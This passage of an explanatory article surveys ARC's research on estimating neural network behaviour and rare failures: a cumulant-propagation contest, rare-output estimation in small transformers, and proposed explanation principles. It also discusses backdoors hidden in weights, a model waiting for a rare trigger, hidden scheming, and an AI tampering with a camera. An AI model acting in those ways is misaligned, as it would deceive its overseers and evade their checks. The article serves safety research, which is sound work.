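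Submissions closed on 17 October. The most detailed public account of a Phase 2 entry is from September, when 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, described a version of third-order cumulant propagation that ranked about tenth at the time. The table puts it beside the other scores, in billionths:

| Phase | Method | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sampling | 647 |
| 1 | Adapted cumulant propagation (Team Puffi) | About 1,650 |
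| 1 | Evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 155 |
| 1 | Evenly spread inputs with a calculated correction (Team Puffi) | 91 |
| 2 | Plain sampling, as reported by 504aldo | About 1,200 |
| 2 | ARC's example program, K = 2 | 393 |
| 2 | Adapted cumulant propagation, K = 3 (504aldo) | 5.4 |

504aldo's program was as accurate as roughly 3.7 million random runs but used only as much compute as about 16,500, an improvement over plain sampling by a factor of about 200. The better sampling variant in the Phase 1 table was about seven times as good as plain sampling. The same gain in Phase 2 would still have left sampling far behind 504aldo's program.

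These scores are from the public leaderboard. The prizes depended on a separate run on networks no entrant had seen, so a program tuned too closely to the public networks could drop in the final ranking.

The steps that led to 504aldo's entry show how much the higher cumulants matter. ARC's example program, which tracks means and covariances, had a squared error of 3,930 billionths (its score is lower because it used so little of the budget). Adding third cumulants reduced the error to 45 billionths, and a rough treatment of the fourth reduced it to 23. Nearly all the computing went into the third cumulants. Each ReLU layer creates new ones, which every later layer must carry forward, and leaving out the contribution of a single layer made the error about four times as large. Ignoring lopsidedness in the last layer alone made it ten times as large.

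The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget by rearranging the calculation, compressing the contributions of older layers and using a faster matrix multiplication method. Anthropic's model Claude wrote all the code, and 504aldo chose what to try and ran the experiments.

The entry estimates most of the fourth-order information by multiplying the covariances by a fitted number for each layer, so it isn't derived purely from the weights. 504aldo chose these numbers to suit eight public networks and doesn't know why the rule works. Making all the numbers 10% larger or smaller changed the error by about 2% at most, so the result doesn't depend on precise tuning. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered separate prizes for ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in methods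 that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

In September, the leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute. 504aldo tried 25 ways to match them, none of which worked, and concluded that the leaders were probably using an entirely different representation of the cumulants.

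## Can the calculation reach trained networks and rare failures?

The networks in the contest all had random weights, so they did nothing useful. People want to evaluate trained networks, and the failures that worry them most are often too rare to find by sampling.

### Why training defeats the method

Cumulant propagation, the method behind 504aldo's program, saves computation by ignoring complicated relationships between units. These relationships are weak in a wide random network because nothing has coordinated the weights, but training coordinates the weights and can make the relationships stronger.

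Suppose three units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has set the weights so that the third unit always equals the product of the other two. Any two of the units are then independent. All the means and covariances are 0, as they would be for three independent units, so someone who knew only these numbers would put the chance that all three are +1 at 1/8. The true chance is 1/4, because the third unit is +1 whenever the first two are.

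A third-order cumulant reveals this pattern. But if there are ten units and the tenth is the product of the other nine, no cumulant below the tenth order reveals the dependence. A layer of 256 units has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants. A random network is very unlikely to contain such an arrangement, but training may well produce one if it lowers the loss.

The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even in a very simple trained network, with one hidden layer and training only for the weights after it, because the largest cumulants are not necessarily the low-order ones. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, selected by training, plus a random remainder. They leave the details to future work and expect that finding the structure will require access to the training process.

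### Rare outputs of small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small trained transformers, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random token strings, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

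To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, usually 256 for each kind of input. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Suppose a model fails exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester can generate inputs that contain the word half the time and count each failure as two millionths of a failure. The average then comes out at one in a million after a modest number of runs.

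The hard part is working out which inputs to make more common. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score, so it can also find combinations of tokens.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, *quadratic logit decomposition* or QLD, splits the final activations from each run into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,000 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. In the best case, an event with a probability of one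 in 100 million shows up after roughly 10,000 runs.

The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in the logarithm of the probability:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
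| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. The methods rank in the same order on Wu and Hilton's main measure, which penalises underestimates more heavily. Many more runs improved QLD only up to a point, so the assumption of independence seems to be what limits it. All four methods run the model, so even if QLD had done best, it would not have been a way to evaluate the model without running it.

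The figures also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

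Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, can be reached in nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes variations of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the earlier methods they tested on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the other model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

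That makes QLD the more cautious choice for a safety audit, though it could also flag a harmless model. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that some of the activations their method samples may not correspond to any real text. They tested only models with up to four layers and caution that the results may not hold for modern ones.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling can count only the failures it finds. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that code's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A search would similarly fail to find the long secret password that triggers a backdoor. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, the team has since moved to theoretical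 work on simpler models, such as networks with random weights.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's optimism about rare events comes from cases in which structure makes them easy to estimate. Its example is a detector that calls an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million, and somebody who understands the network can tell that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

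10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate each condition separately.

However, this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the second condition held in a tenth of the cases where the first did, and the third in a tenth of the cases where both did, the chance would be 10⁻⁸, ten billion times higher.

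The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

To state this in symbols, let M be the architecture, θ the weights, π the explanation and ε the tolerated error. The network's input has two random parts, c and x. For a fixed c, let m(c) be the average output over all x, and v(c) the variance. The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε

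mean over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c))² ≤ ε² · mean over c of v(c)

G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, which is 10,000 runs when ε is 0.01. The right-hand side is the squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.

The input has two parts so that the explanation can't just list the answers. If the only question were the network's overall average, the explanation could contain the answer. But there is a different question for every c, so there are too many answers to write down.

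G also has to be mechanistic, a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define formally. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer gives the usual working definition, which is that a mechanistic estimator never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It may still check cases chosen at random.

ARC illustrates the intuition with a circuit that has 100 on-off inputs. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would be enough to detect the difference. With so many possible inputs, a gap this large can't be an accident, so something about the circuit must explain it.

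Perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to list those ten inputs, and the estimator can check all the combinations. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it can assume that the circuit outputs 1 for half of the rest and still do slightly better than sampling.

An estimator that only matches sampling would be of little use for rare failures, since always answering "zero" beats N random runs when a failure's probability is below 1/N. As *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* points out, this answer requires no work or observations. An estimator could therefore satisfy the principle and still ignore every failure too rare to sample. ARC expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on highly structured ones, including trained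 networks, but this is a hope that the principle doesn't guarantee.

### Building the explanation during training

Even if an explanation exists, people may be unable to find it. ARC therefore has another version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains.

Let s be the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the random choices made in training. A training program T turns s into the weights T(s). The conjecture is that every T has a matching program E that turns s into an explanation E(s) in at most about the time training takes. Given E(s), the estimator should match sampling on average over the seeds.

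E would follow training step by step and record structure as it forms. If E took as long as training, it would double the cost, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the weights, because only the estimator has to use it. ARC sees this as the main difference between its approach and most interpretability research, in which researchers look for explanations that people can understand.

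ARC has tried this on the network with one hidden layer. The network's output, before a final activation function, is close to a polynomial in the inputs, and the explanation lists information about the polynomial's coefficients. ARC believes that a program could learn this information alongside training. The estimator then uses the information to build an infinite series and adds it up. When ARC described this work in 2025, it could compute the sum by brute force for an enormous hidden layer, but was still looking for an efficient method for smaller ones.

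Winer discusses a more ambitious case, the game-playing network AlphaZero, which learned without a set of training examples. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random seed determines all its weights. This program is in a sense a complete explanation of the network, but using it would mean repeating the whole training. Winer suggests a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

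Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked, because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

### Limits on inspecting weights

Even with a good explanation, a network's exact average output is too hard to compute in general, because networks can encode logic puzzles. Formal verification is hard for the same reason. If a network outputs 1 for every solution of a puzzle and 0 for every other assignment, its average is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An estimate that allows some error avoids this problem, unless it has to distinguish a tiny average from zero.

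Another limit is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide behaviour in a network so that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would detect it.

There are also positive results. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the Alignment Research Center studied backdoors as a formal game. An attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, then changes the function's answer on the trigger while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged. A defender sees the changed function and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

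The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new model on them, and compares the two on the input in question. The examples almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the model learns the original behaviour. Because the trigger is itself a random input, the model will probably give the original output on it, and the disagreement with the suspect function reveals the trigger. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning.

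This defence runs the suspect function many times and relies on the trigger being typical. A real attacker could choose a very unusual trigger, and the copy might be wrong on it for other reasons.

For behaviour that nobody deliberately hid, ARC relies on the *no-coincidence principle*, which is that whenever a system does something that a simple estimate makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason. One of Winer's examples is a reversible circuit, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. With three bits, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match the eight inputs to the eight outputs, so a random matching leaves every input unchanged with probability 1/40,320. With ten bits, the probability is 1 over a number with more than 2,600 digits. If someone found a ten-bit circuit that left every input unchanged, it would be reasonable to look for a reason, such as the second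 half undoing the first.

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, by ARC's Eric Neyman, turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits with 3n bits. Such a circuit has 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit is random, each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 2ⁿ such cases, or 1,024 if n is 10, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

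The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some fairly short explanation for every circuit that has no such case, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The checker may be wrong about the other 1%, so an explanation can be weaker than a proof.

The cryptographic limit implies that finding the explanation from the finished weights may be infeasible even if the conjecture is true. Winer therefore concludes that somebody has to watch training and record new structures as they form.

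An outside auditor may therefore need a genuine record of a model's training as well as its weights. The auditor might also have to trust whoever produced the explanation. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation, because some facts about how training selected the weights may have no short, checkable justification.

### Can the programme succeed?

Paul Christiano, who announced his return as ARC's executive director in August 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually made sense of nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a process like training could do both. He thinks this is less than 50% likely.

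Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks the research is worth pursuing as a backup because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

David Matolcsi, a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 because of his doubts, thinks the ambitious plan has roughly no chance of working. He described the obstacles in a series of posts that ARC publicised on its website.

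One obstacle is that some facts about a network's behavior have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training text did. But if we also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, we leave out what an auditor wants to know. An explanation can also try to cover too much. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity, and the program that explains the model shouldn't use up its running time deriving the laws that connect them.

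ARC also hopes to detect anomalies, meaning answers that look good for the wrong internal reason. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a camera shows the diamond is still there. The explanation "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" accounts for the picture equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the camera. Matolcsi doesn't see how ARC would limit such explanations. Winer concedes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and says the work is mostly on hold.

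Matolcsi worries most about whether ARC can estimate rare events at all. For example, a model might misbehave only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. How often prompts have all three traits depends on the people who write them, and can't be determined from the model's weights. He also asks how likely ChatGPT is to end a long answer to ten random English words with a death threat. He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many different stories could lead to that ending.

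He adds that a model could wait for a signal that hardly any test distribution would include, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody has factored. The signal's estimated probability would be so small that training against the estimate would barely affect the model.

One ARC researcher replied that a formal theory of explanations would probably be useful even if these plans failed. After thinking it over, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that every realistic safety application would have to address the question of brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

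Another reply compared the problem to ordinary training. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive, but training determines this, so a well-designed search for explanations might do so too. Matolcsi answered that training only has to produce a model that performs well, while the search would also have to explain hidden scheming reliably, even where the scheming doesn't affect performance.

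Christiano returned to the discussion in 2026 with bolder answers, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to predict how much less often a chess-playing network wins after losing its queen more accurately than by playing out the games.

On this view, only facts about the outside data can count as brute facts, and the method should prefer simple ones. It should prefer "Obama follows Barack" to "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also no longer thinks anyone has to decide how much effort each fact deserves. One explanation, about as long as the list of weights, should answer typical questions about the network.

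Winer argues, for a related reason, that we can learn about the inputs from samples as long as our analysis of the model is mechanistic. Training has optimised the weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nobody has optimised nature to do so.

These answers give a clearer rule for what needs explaining, but they also make the task harder. ARC has fully explained a trained network with ten weights and more or less explained one with 32, but it has not yet explained the one with 432. The answers are less helpful with Matolcsi's point about prompts, because an estimate of a rare failure can't be more reliable than the description of the inputs it is based on. In the experiments on trained transformers, the methods that searched for failing inputs did better than the ones that extrapolated from internals, at least on Wu and Hilton's scoring.

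A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that would test and improve the assumptions people make when they analyse a model statistically, instead of aiming for a universal theory of interpretability. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since work on these explanations began.

Christiano accepts that the new plan is more ambitious, but he thinks it has the advantage of being easier to prove wrong. ARC can test it first on networks that do purely computational tasks, without real-world data. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
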